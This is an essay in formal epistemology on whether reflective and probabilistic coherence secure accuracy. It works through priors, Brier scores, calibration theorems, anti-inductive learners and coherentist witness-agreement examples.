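# Reflective coherence and accuracy in possible minds

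## The question and the terms it uses

A mind is reflectively coherent when it examines its own reasoning, using that same reasoning, and finds nothing it would change. Philosophers and theorists of rational agency are interested in this state because a mind can check itself only with its own reasoning. A reflectively coherent mind can still be wrong about the world. How often that would happen, and what besides self-examination could make a mind right, are questions partly for epistemology and partly for the study of possible agents.

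Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) raised the question in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. His essay starts from the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. People believe this because the sun has always risen, and they trust that reason because the future has so far resembled the past. Anyone who asks why it should continue to do so gets the same answer again. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity because people can examine their rules of reasoning only with the minds they have, and he thinks the examination is still worth making. He then raises an objection to his own position. If somebody generated minds at random and let each one settle into reflective coherence, wouldn't most of them be incorrect? He replies, "Ah, but we evolved by natural selection; we were not generated randomly."

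The exchange contains three claims, and they need quite different kinds of support.

- Coherence does not secure accuracy. One coherent mind with false beliefs is enough to show this.
- Most coherent minds produced at random are wrong. No number of examples can show this, because it is a claim about proportions.
- Natural selection makes the human case different. This is a claim about history and mechanism, and it takes more than the observation that human minds are not random. A process can be far from random and still turn out minds that are badly wrong.

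Yudkowsky illustrates the claim about coherence with a sheet of paper that has two lines on it: everything on this sheet is true, and the mass of a helium atom is 20 grams. Anyone who believes the first line has to accept the second, and will find no fault with the sheet by its own standard. But a helium atom weighs about 6.6 × 10⁻²⁴ grams. Even if the figure had been right, it would have been a coincidence, since nothing connects the ink with any helium. On the claim about selection, he says only that evolution would quickly have eliminated brains that learned backwards from experience, and he grants that it fitted the human brain to the savanna and not to mathematics. He gives no argument about proportions. He also doesn't define "reflective coherence", so the terms need some care.

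### Degrees of belief and how they change

Most of the relevant literature describes a mind by its degrees of belief, or credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1. Somebody who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, a core norm of the field is that credences in a set of rival possibilities should be non-negative and sum to 1. A person who gives 0.8 to rain and 0.4 to no rain breaks this norm, because the two credences sum to 1.2.

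Learning has a norm of its own, called conditioning. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, states it by way of conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A mind that learns B, and nothing more, should revise its credence, or degree of belief, in A to P(A | B). This is called conditioning. For example, if the mind learns that a fair die has landed on an even number, it should raise its credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3. A mind has probabilistic coherence if its credences obey the probability axioms and it revises them by conditioning.

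A prior is the set of probabilities that a mind gives to all possible courses of experience before it has had any. Neth's smallest example has two emeralds, each green or blue, which makes four courses of experience: GG, GB, BG and BB. Giving each of them 1/4 makes learning impossible, even though it looks fair in ignorance. Once the first emerald turns out green, the chance that the second is green is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, the same as before. With a hundred emeralds, the chance that the last is green is still 1/2 after the other 99 have turned out green. If a second mind's prior instead gives 1/3 each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each", seeing a green emerald raises the chance that the other is green from 1/2 to 2/3. The two minds condition in the same way and differ only in their priors. As Neth points out, the prior already contains the policy for responding to evidence when inquiry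 begins.

The length-weighted prior, or Solomonoff prior, comes up often in this field because it formalises a preference for simple hypotheses. It gives each computable hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit of its shortest program, so a hypothesis needing 100 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one needing 110. Neth (2022) names two well-known problems with this prior in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and no computer can calculate them. There are responses to both problems, and the usual response to the first is that Solomonoff priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate.

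A mind is reflectively coherent if it would approve of its own way of forming beliefs on examining it. A woman who plans her week by horoscopes, but whose own standards of evidence would rule them out, is not reflectively coherent, because she would change something if she examined how she forms her beliefs. This property is different from probabilistic coherence, which a weather program has if it conditions correctly on every new reading, even though it does not evaluate its own reasoning.

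### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the closeness of degrees of belief to the truth, as measured by a scoring rule. Unlike either kind of coherence, it depends on what the world is like. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, which sums the squared distances between each degree of belief and the truth value of the proposition (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. A forecaster whose degree of belief in rain was 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

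Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency. It rains on 80% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy, though people often treat them as the same thing. Take the sequence 010101... and a forecaster who, before every digit, gives a 50% chance that it will be a 1. Half the digits are 1s, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts don't help predict any particular digit, and over a hundred digits her total Brier score is 25, where 0 is perfect. Someone who notices the alternation and forecasts 0% and 100% in turn is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0. A more cautious forecaster who notices it but gives only 20% and 80% is badly calibrated, since the things he calls 80% likely always happen. He still scores 4, far better than the forecaster who always says 50%.

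Coherent learners can get stuck in the same position as the constant forecaster. Neth considers emeralds that alternate GBGBGB... and a reasoner whose prior treats every overall frequency of green as equally likely, the same prior that learned sensibly in the case of two emeralds. Under this prior, the forecast depends on how many emeralds of each colour have appeared, not on their order, so it stays around 1/2 however long the pattern continues. A reasoner with the length-weighted prior would do better, because a very short program can print the same two symbols over and over.

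### Two reasoners and one urn

Yudkowsky illustrates what a prior does with an urn of red and white balls. Of the first nine balls drawn, three are red and six are white. What is the probability that the tenth is red?

One reasoner thinks that the maker of the urn picked a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and used it as the fixed chance of red for every ball. Laplace's law of succession then applies: after r red and w white balls, the chance that the next ball is red is (r + 1)/(r + w + 2), which here is 4/11. Another reasoner thinks that the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, so seven red and four white remain and the chance is 7/11. Both are coherent and have conditioned correctly on the same nine draws. Before the first draw, both gave red a probability of 1/2.

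The table adds a third reasoner, who treats each ball as an independent fair coin toss. It also gives each reasoner's expected Brier score on the tenth ball under each story about the urn.

| Belief about the urn | Red on first ball | Red on tenth ball | Expected score if the maker used a random number | Expected score if it began with ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random proportion | 1/2 | 4/11 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
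| Ten red, ten white | 1/2 | 7/11 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Independent fair tosses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So a reasoner with the wrong prior does worse after nine observations than one who has learned nothing from them. *Inductive Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the same point with a smaller urn. After three red balls in a row, drawn without replacement, a reasoner who believes the urn started with five red and five white balls gives a probability of 2/7 that the next is red. One who started out thinking every proportion of red equally likely gives 4/5. Yudkowsky writes that assumptions speed up learning when they favour what actually occurs, but leave the reasoner worse off than having none when they favour what does not.

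Someone who believes the urn holds ten balls of each color expects red less after each red ball is drawn. This is reasonable for an urn with fixed contents, and Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to the sunrise. Imagine someone certain that each day's sunrise depends on a slip of paper drawn from a great barrel, that the barrel holds a limited number of slips saying "Yes", and that nobody puts a slip back. Each sunrise would make this person think the next one less likely. An anti-inductive prior is one that works this way generally, so that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again.

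Such a prior is easy to write down. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, shows how to turn any forecasting rule into a prior by multiplying its successive forecasts along each possible sequence. Laplace's rule gives the sequence RWWRR a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60, and the same method gives RRRRR 1/6. A reader's comment under the essay gives code for the reverse of Laplace's rule, which gives red a probability of (w + 1)/(r + w + 2). This rule gives RWWRR 1/20 and RRRRR only 1/720, so it favours varied sequences. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1 over all 32 sequences of five balls, so the backward learner violates no axiom. After a thousand reds in a row, it gives the next red a probability of 1/1,002. Yudkowsky imagines such beings citing their unbroken record of failure as support for their prior.

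### The space of possible minds

A single coherent anti-inductive mind would show that coherence does not guarantee accuracy. A claim about "most possible minds" also requires some idea of which minds are possible.

The phrase "space of possible minds" goes back to a 1984 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman wanted to survey what different systems can do, from infants and chimpanzees to mice and computers running different programs, and to explain what enables them to do it. Sloman rejected the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without, but he also denied that the space is a smooth continuum and expected it to have many discontinuities. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, kinds of evolved intelligence that could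 have arisen but never did, and every artificial intelligence that people might build.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) draws the space of possible minds as a map on which all of humanity fits into a tiny dot, and warns against generalizing about the whole space. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim that all of them do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true. On this reasoning, the existence of a coherent anti-inductive mind is easy to accept. The reasoning doesn't establish how common such minds are, because it counts the possible minds without showing how many of them are coherent and anti-inductive.

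Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, makes the space of possible minds more definite by equating minds with programs. Every program is a string of binary digits and so corresponds to a whole number, which makes minds countable. There are infinitely many of them, because one can always copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the favourite to N + 1. Yampolskiy concedes that "mind" has no universal definition and that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can sort the programs that are minds from those that are not. In an infinite collection, "most" also has no meaning without a distribution over minds, which is a rule for drawing one.

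### Five maps of a city

Yudkowsky (2008) does not recommend coherence as a goal. *My Kind of Reflection*, a follow-up written two days after the essay on justification, compares beliefs to maps. Five accurate maps of the same city must agree with one another. But if somebody draws one map from fantasy and makes four copies, those five also agree, and none of them is any use for finding a way across the city. Agreement among maps therefore does not show that they are accurate. A reply in the discussion under *Priors as Mathematical Objects* uses the same image to explain that Bayesian updating guarantees "a certain kind of consistency, but not correctness".

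Yudkowsky sees coherence as a by-product of trying to get things right. His example is an artificial intelligence that rewrites its own source code. It looks for the code with the best expected results and replaces whatever it judges to be worse, so it ends up approving of what is left, even though it wasn't aiming for consistency. For the same reason, he says, reflective consistency is no special reason to trust a mind.

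That account seems right but incomplete. The program evaluates each rewrite using its current expectations, and so would a program that began with an anti-inductive prior. Either could reach a state in which it would make no further changes to itself. An outsider who learns that a mind is reflectively coherent can therefore conclude that its reasoning survives its own scrutiny, but can conclude much less about how good its original prior was. Yudkowsky holds that a loop of self-examination differs from plain circular logic, but he says that he has not formalised the difference and is still trying to work out his theory of reflection.

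## What coherence guarantees and what it leaves open

Probabilistic coherence protects a mind from certain mistakes that it could find without looking at the world, and mathematicians and philosophers have worked out fairly exactly which ones. A coherent mind can still be wrong about almost everything else, and some of the same mathematics explains why it won't expect to be wrong.

### Bets that lose in every case

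The oldest argument for coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked on it independently in the 1920s and 1930s. They treated a degree of belief as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in no rain, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

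If a person's credences are coherent, nobody can assemble a finite package of bets at her own prices that loses her money in every case. Each bet gains zero on average by her own probabilities, so the whole package does too. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative average.

The argument extends to learning. Take a mind that gives a six a probability of 1/3 on the supposition that a fair die lands even, but plans to move to 1/2 if it learns that the die has landed even. Before the roll, the bookmaker makes two deals with it:

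- He buys a ticket from the mind for a third of a dollar. It pays him a dollar on a six, and the deal is off if the number is odd.
- He sells the mind a ticket for a twelfth of a dollar. It pays a sixth of a dollar if the number is even.

If the number is odd, the mind loses a twelfth of a dollar on the ticket it bought. If the number is even, it gains a twelfth on that ticket, but it will now pay half a dollar to buy back the ticket on a six that it sold for a third. It loses a sixth on that trade, so it again ends up a twelfth of a dollar down. A mind that planned to condition would have bought the ticket back for a third and lost nothing on that trade.

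A mind could refuse all bets and still have credences in rain and no rain that sum to 1.2. The usual answer is that the betting loss is a symptom of an error in the credences themselves. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't are, as a matter of logic, worth exactly $1 together, but the mind values them at $1.20. Because the error is logical, a bookmaker can exploit it without knowing anything about the weather, and correcting it teaches the mind nothing about the weather.

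### A coherent rival that is always more accurate

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence based on accuracy instead of money. One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate however the world turns out. The argument relies on a theorem that Kelley (2020) sets out in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*. For a mind with opinions on finitely many propositions, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score in 1974, and Predd and colleagues extended it to a wide class of scoring rules in 2009.

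Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have a Brier score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So the second pair is better by 0.02, and anyone can work this out without knowing whether A is true.

The reason is easy to see on a graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The point (1, 0) represents A being true, and (0, 1) represents A being false. The coherent pairs of credences lie on the straight line between these points, and the Brier score is the squared distance from a pair to whichever end is the truth. The perpendicular from an incoherent pair such as (0.6, 0.6) meets the line at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end is the squared length of the perpendicular, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end, 0.50. Moving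 to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the Brier score by 0.02 whether A is true or false. Moving along the line from there can only improve the score for one possible truth by worsening it for the other.

The theorem guarantees that at least one coherent pair is more accurate than the incoherent pair in both cases, but not that every coherent pair is. Here, only coherent pairs with a credence in A between about 0.49 and 0.51 are more accurate in both cases. The table shows how other coherent pairs compare.

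| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Coherent | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 2 |

If A is false, the coherent pair 0.99 and 0.01 scores almost four times as badly as the incoherent pair. Nothing dominates the coherent pair, because it would have scored extremely well if A had been true. Being undominated is a very weak merit. The worst possible score on a proposition and its negation is 2, and the only way to get it is to hold the coherent credences of 1 in whichever is false and 0 in the other.

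Priors range over infinitely many courses of experience, so it matters whether the theorem holds for infinitely many propositions. Kelley proves that incoherence is still a fault in that case, because some coherent rival is never less accurate and is sometimes more accurate. But a coherent mind can now be dominated too. Suppose someone has picked a whole number, and for every N a mind gives a credence of 1/√(N + 1) to the proposition that the number is at least N. These credences are coherent. Every proposition with N above the chosen number is false and adds 1/(N + 1) to the mind's Brier score, and these terms sum to infinity whatever the number is. Another mind is certain, for no reason, that the number is 7. If the number is really 12, this dogmatist is wrong about five propositions and scores 5. Her score is finite whatever the number is, so she dominates the coherent mind.

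The example depends partly on how one adds up infinitely many errors. Kelley cites a result by Walsh that if each proposition on the list counts half as much as the one before, the scores stay finite and the whole theorem holds again. So even the claim that nothing dominates a coherent mind depends on how one weights the errors.

### Why a mind expects its own beliefs to do best

A mind with a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood is badly wrong, and one might expect it to find this out by assessing its own accuracy. It can't, as long as it has only its own credences to assess with. Suppose its credence in A is p and it considers reporting x instead. By its own lights A is true with probability p, so on this one proposition it expects a Brier score of

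p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the right-hand side. Its first term doesn't depend on x, and its second reaches its minimum of zero only when x = p. The mind therefore expects to do best by reporting what it believes. At a credence of 0.9, it expects a score of 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

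The proof holds for any p, including a terrible one. If only 30% of the things to which this mind gives 0.9 are true, its average penalty will be 0.57, more than six times what it expected. It would have done much better by saying 0.5 every time. But it uses the same 0.9 to calculate its expected penalty, so it still expects 0.9 to score best.

A learner that uses the backward version of Laplace's rule is an extreme case. After a thousand red balls in a row, its total Brier score is about 988, where 1,000 is the worst possible. It is still almost certain that the next ball will be white, so it expects to score about 0.001 on that ball. It expects that the forecast from the ordinary Laplace's rule would score 0.997. The learner can know its own record and still expect this, because its prior gives it no reason to expect another failure after a long run of them.

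A prior that treats all sequences as equally likely never learns, but its failure is harder to expose by its own standards. In *Inductive prior*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with this prior watching a coin land heads thirty times in a row. The mind expects a Brier score of 0.25 on each toss and gets it whatever the coin does, so its total after thirty heads is 7.5, exactly as it predicted. Laplace's rule would have scored better, about 0.61 in total, and now gives heads a probability of 31/32. But the mind attributes that record to luck and expects Laplace's rule to score 0.47 on the next toss, against 0.25 for itself.

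*Rationality quotes* (2010), a monthly thread on the online forum LessWrong, contains a sentence that describes this situation: "Some priors are too ineffective to notice they are ineffective." The sentence appears to be a commenter's own rather than Yudkowsky's, although the exchange around it draws on his essay *Inductive Bias*. The commenter was answering someone who held that a prior can't be correct or incorrect, since anyone comparing priors must use the one they already have. Another participant replied that a sighted person sees better than a blind person, even though the blind person can't recognise them by sight.

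That reply seems logically right to me, but the first commenter also had a point, because the dispute is about what a mind can establish for itself.

 

The same commenter observed that people sometimes find priors that they expect to work better than their own. This is consistent with the algebra above, which compares a mind's credence only with a fixed number x. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski points out that a mind can believe somebody else knows more without knowing what that person believes. A mind with a credence of 0.5 in rain expects to score 0.25, and expects a friend who will look out of the window first to score 0, because her report will vary with the weather. Demski's own example is a mind that hasn't worked out the prime factors of a number and can reasonably prefer the beliefs of a program that will. People are often in this position, since they rarely work out everything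 their beliefs imply. Deferring to others is less likely to help a mind whose prior is anti-inductive about forecasters as well as balls, because that mind would treat a forecaster's long record of success as a reason for distrust.

In *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, Schwarz tries to escape the circle by defining a good prior as one that tends to lead to the truth. The prior that leads most directly to the truth gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, but that describes someone who knows everything, and knowledge is different from rationality. He therefore looks for priors that would lead to the truth even if things had turned out otherwise. This requires a view, held before any evidence, of how things could easily have turned out, and the only source he can find for that view is his own prior. A prior then counts as robustly truth-conducive to the extent that it agrees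 with his. Schwarz calls this position peculiar and says he would be happy to do better but doesn't know how.

### Certain of being calibrated

Calibration looks like an easier standard to meet, since a mind that can't tell which of its beliefs are false might still know how many are. Dorst (2023) gives the basic result in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*. If a mind has a credence of 0.8 in each of 100 claims, its best estimate of the number of true ones is 80, the sum of those credences. If it also treats the claims as independent, it will be about 95% sure that between 72 and 88 of them are true. With more claims, the range for the proportion that are true narrows around 80%.

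In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved a much stronger version for forecasts that go on for ever. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, explains it with a forecaster who gives a probability of snow each day after seeing the weather on all previous days. The day's discrepancy is 1 minus the forecast if it snows, and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if the average discrepancy tends to zero, both over all days and over any endless selection of days that a computer program could make from the past weather and the day's forecast, before the day's weather is known. Dawid showed that every Bayesian forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in this sense. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected discrepancy each day is zero given everything so far, like the expected winnings in a fair game, and the average of such winnings tends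 to zero in the long run.

Three years later, David Oakes and Dawid showed that no forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. An adversary who controls the weather could make it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster would then fail on two very simple selections of days. On days with low forecasts it always snows, so the average discrepancy is above 0.5. On the other days it never snows, so the average is −0.5 or lower.

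The adversary's sequence can look ordinary. Against Laplace's rule, the first forecast is 1/2, so there is no snow. The next forecast is 1/3, so it snows. The forecast then returns to 1/2 and there is no snow, then falls to 2/5 and it snows. The weather alternates forever, and the forecaster gives 1/2 before every dry day and a little less than 1/2 before every snowy one. Choosing forecasts at random doesn't help if the adversary still sees the probability before choosing the weather, although a randomising forecaster can win some versions of the game.

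Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that uncountably many sequences defeat each forecaster, and that uncountably many defeat every computable forecaster at once. Dawid answered that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

Belot uses topology to contest that answer. Topologists call a set meagre if it is negligible in a particular sense, and a property typical if the exceptions to it form a meagre set. Banach and Mazur devised a game that tests whether a set is meagre. Two players take turns extending a string of 0s and 1s, each adding as many digits as they like. The first player tries to make the infinite result fall inside the set, and the second tries to keep it out. The set is meagre exactly when the second player can always win.

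Let the set be all weather sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated. On each of her turns, the second player defies the forecast every day until the average discrepancy reaches 0.25 on the low-forecast days or falls below −0.25 on the others. The first player can't prevent this, however long a record of successful forecasts he has built. After a thousand low-forecast days with an average discrepancy of zero, for example, she need only defy the forecast on another thousand. Because she does this on every turn, the averages can't both settle at zero, and the forecaster is miscalibrated on the finished sequence. Every forecaster therefore fails on typical sequences. There are only countably many computable forecasters, so all of them fail together on a typical sequence.

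But a set of sequences can be typical in the topological sense and still have probability 0. The same game shows that the sequences in which the share of heads settles at any value are meagre. On every turn, the second player adds a run of heads long enough to bring the share above 90%, then a run of tails long enough to bring it below 10%. Yet with probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence whose share of heads settles at one half. So we shouldn't expect a coin to produce a topologically typical sequence, and Belot's proof gives no reason to expect the weather to produce one.

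But the probabilities in Dawid's answer come from the forecasters themselves, so a forecaster who cites them as evidence of reliability is again checking a prior against itself. Belot's conclusion therefore concerns rationality, not how often forecasters fail. He argues that if rationality consists in having coherent probabilities and updating them by conditioning, it requires people to be certain of success at a task even though they know that the possibilities in which they succeed are topologically rare. He grants that this is no special problem for practical statisticians, since calibration in the infinite long run is far from anything they need to decide.

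### Rational and miscalibrated

Dorst approaches calibration from psychology. When 200 people answered questions such as whether Denver or Phoenix has the larger population, their average confidence was 75%, but only 45% of their answers were right. Psychologists often infer from results like this that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst objects that when a rational person expects to be calibrated, that doesn't give anyone else a reason to expect it too, and he offers cases where the inference fails.

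A student whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook can reason sensibly and still be wrong about a great deal. Or suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and somebody will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, the rational credence in heads is 60% for every toss. But either all ten tosses will land heads or none will, so anyone with that credence knows in advance that they will be miscalibrated.

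The urn example shows that a forecaster can expect to be calibrated on average and still be certain that her estimate will miss. Her estimate that 60% will be true averages two possible results, 100% and 0%, and the tosses are far from independent. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because his forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. With that feedback, the urn forecaster would know after one toss which kind of coin it was, and every later forecast would be right.

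Dorst still accepts calibration as evidence of rationality. He thinks that the rate at which people are right is often a good sign of how rational they are, provided that researchers first work out what miscalibration to expect from a rational person. His argument implies that some people who are wrong are still rational, so an outsider can't infer that a mind is accurate from its coherence, or that it is incoherent from its mistakes.

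### Reasoning as a Bayesian and endorsing it

Probabilistic coherence doesn't guarantee that a mind would approve of its own way of reasoning. Demski distinguishes simple Bayesians from reflective ones. A simple Bayesian reasons by the laws of probability and updates by conditioning. A reflective Bayesian also believes whatever is needed to justify reasoning that way.

The laws of probability don't supply that endorsement. Demski goes through several beliefs that could:

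- **My prior is the best one.** This treats the prior as though it were the actual frequency of different possible universes. The proof that a mind expects its own credences to do best gives no support to anything so strong, since it leaves room for better-informed minds.
- **Only observation can improve my beliefs.** On this view there is nothing to gain by thinking longer. Demski can see no justification for it except in a mind with unlimited computing power.
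- **The truth is among my hypotheses.** This is realizability. It promises good decisions eventually, but whether it holds depends on the world.
- **One of my hypotheses is the best available, even if none is true.** This is more plausible, and delivers most of the same benefits.
- **I am calibrated, or can easily become so.** A person can watch their record and adjust, although Demski notes that calibration is computationally difficult in general.

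Demski gives an example in which the assumption that some hypothesis must be best fails. A mind watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. It starts with equal credence in each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and every tail halves them, so a lead of ten heads makes the odds 1,024 to 1. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps shifting between heads and tails, and eventually passes any given size in both directions. After a thousand tosses it is typically around thirty one way or the other, which makes the mind almost certain of one false hypothesis, and later it will become almost certain of the other.

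When the mind is nearly certain of either hypothesis, its forecast is close to 1/3 or 2/3 and its average Brier score is about 0.278 per toss. If it ignored the tosses and kept its credence evenly divided, it would forecast 1/2 and score 0.25, so conditioning makes its forecasts less accurate here. A simple Bayesian who recognised that this could happen might, on reflection, prefer another rule, such as keeping its credence evenly divided or adding "fair coin" to its hypotheses. Probabilistic coherence is therefore not enough for reflective coherence or for accuracy.

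Demski also examines the flawed argument that I must be calibrated because I would correct any miscalibration I thought I had. A person can believe they are miscalibrated without knowing in which direction, as anyone facing Dorst's urn does. The argument also wrongly assumes that a wish to correct one's probabilities would count against it, when the wish might be a good reason to change them in a way that conditioning doesn't allow.

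### Whether coherence and accuracy are complementary

Demski suspects that assumptions like these drop out when people summarise technical papers, until readers remember only the conclusion. A recent defence of induction shows how much an argument can depend on them. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, argues that the problem of induction dissolves once people ask for coherent beliefs instead of a proof that the future will resemble the past. He calls coherence and accuracy "complementary dimensions of rationality", and holds that coherent beliefs are exactly those that remain stable and conducive to accuracy as evidence comes in.

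Costa bases the claim on Joyce's argument and several later works. One is a 2006 proof by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that conditioning is the only way of updating that maximises expected epistemic utility, roughly the accuracy a mind expects to have after learning. Another is Richard Pettigrew's derivation of the laws of probability from accuracy dominance. These results give anyone who cares about accuracy a reason to avoid incoherence, and they give a mind that trusts its prior a reason to condition on what it learns.

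However, Greaves and Wallace's proof calculates expected accuracy from the mind's own prior. The backward learner with the thousand red balls also maximises its expected accuracy by conditioning, yet new evidence makes its coherent credences less accurate. So "precisely" is too strong. Coherence removes one kind of avoidable inaccuracy, and how much inaccuracy remains depends on how well the prior fits the world.

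Costa discusses a case in which this matters. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow increases with every sunrise, but the probability that it will rise forever stays at exactly zero, however long the record. The statistician Harold Jeffreys put half of the prior on the hypothesis that the sun will rise forever and spread the other half evenly, as Laplace had spread the whole. After 98 sunrises, his version gives that hypothesis a probability of 99/100. Both methods are coherent and use the same evidence, so the disagreement comes from their priors. Costa says that the data can't settle how much prior weight the hypothesis should get.

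He also cites Jan Sprenger's argument that coherent updating tends to make beliefs match the world in the long run. That would link coherence to accuracy much more strongly than anything in the dominance theorems, but it needs assumptions about the prior and the source of the evidence. In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), Shalizi constructs examples where Bayesian learning reaches absurd conclusions even with well-behaved data and harmless-looking priors.

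## When agreement among beliefs is a sign of truth

A mind can have coherent probabilities even if its beliefs are unrelated. Its credences about rain, helium and the Peloponnesian War may all obey the axioms without bearing on one another. Coherentists in epistemology have a stronger notion of coherence, in which beliefs support one another, so that each is more likely to be true if the others are. Many of them hope that a large body of mutually supporting beliefs is probably true for that reason. If so, a mind whose beliefs fit together would have more in its favour than the dominance theorems can show.

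### The coherentist hope

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces coherentism as an answer to a regress of reasons. Suppose Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. She has reasons for believing that she has prepared well, and those reasons need reasons of their own. Foundationalists end the regress with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain. Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by being part of that system.

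In 1946 C. I. Lewis defined mutual support in terms of probability. He called a set of statements "congruent" if each becomes more probable when all the others are assumed to be true. For example, three statements about a robbery might be that John was at the scene, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these follows from the other two, but each becomes more likely if the other two are true. BonJour's criteria for coherence also include logical consistency, strong inferential connections throughout the system, and few unexplained anomalies.

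If we replace John with James in all three statements, and nothing favoured either man to begin with, the new statements support one another exactly as well as the old ones did. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there are others that are just as coherent and contradict it. With ten equally likely suspects there are ten such stories, and mutual support can't show which one is true. The related isolation objection is that support among beliefs is internal to the system, so it's unclear why it should indicate anything about the world outside.

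Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as memories or what someone seems to see. Donald Davidson instead argued that anyone's beliefs must be mostly true. Lewis thought that beliefs close to experience need some credibility of their own before their agreement counts for anything. BonJour disagreed, and both argued from the example of witnesses who tell the same story.

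### Ten suspects and two witnesses

Lewis argued that false witnesses have many stories to choose from, so they are unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Each witness is reliable with probability 0.3, in which case she names the culprit. Otherwise she names one of the ten at random. She therefore names the culprit with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and any particular innocent suspect with probability 0.07.

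If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty is

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.07) = 0.37.

If a second witness independently names him too, 0.37 and 0.07 in the fraction become 0.37² and 0.07², and the probability rises to about 0.76. A third witness would raise it to 0.94.

| What the police have | Probability that John is guilty |
|---|---|
| No reports | 10% |
| One report naming John | 37% |
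| Two independent reports naming John | 76% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 37% |
| Two reports from witnesses who are never reliable | 10% |

A copied report adds nothing, because the second witness would have named John whether or not he did it. Yudkowsky's five copies of one imaginary map would likewise agree whether or not the map was accurate. Witnesses who are never reliable name John with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or innocent, so even if a thousand of them named him, the probability of his guilt would stay at 10%.

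A formula from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, covers all the cases with independent witnesses. If a claim has prior probability a and n witnesses all make it, its probability becomes

a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ),

where x is the chance that a witness makes the claim if it is false, divided by the chance that she makes it if it is true. Here x is 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19. When x is below 1, xⁿ shrinks towards zero as witnesses accumulate. When x is exactly 1, the formula returns a, however large n is. Agreement therefore multiplies reliability that is already present and creates none. A very small amount is enough to start with: 35 witnesses who are each reliable only 1% of the time, and who all name John independently, are slightly better evidence than the two in the example.

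Witnesses can also share a source of error without having met. Suppose a newspaper has printed John's photograph, and every witness who doesn't know the answer names him. A witness is now certain to name John if John is guilty, and has a 70% chance of naming him if he's innocent. Two reports bring the probability of his guilt to only 18%, but a detective who hadn't seen the newspaper would calculate 76%. The beliefs of a single mind are often like these witnesses, because one prior has influenced all of them.

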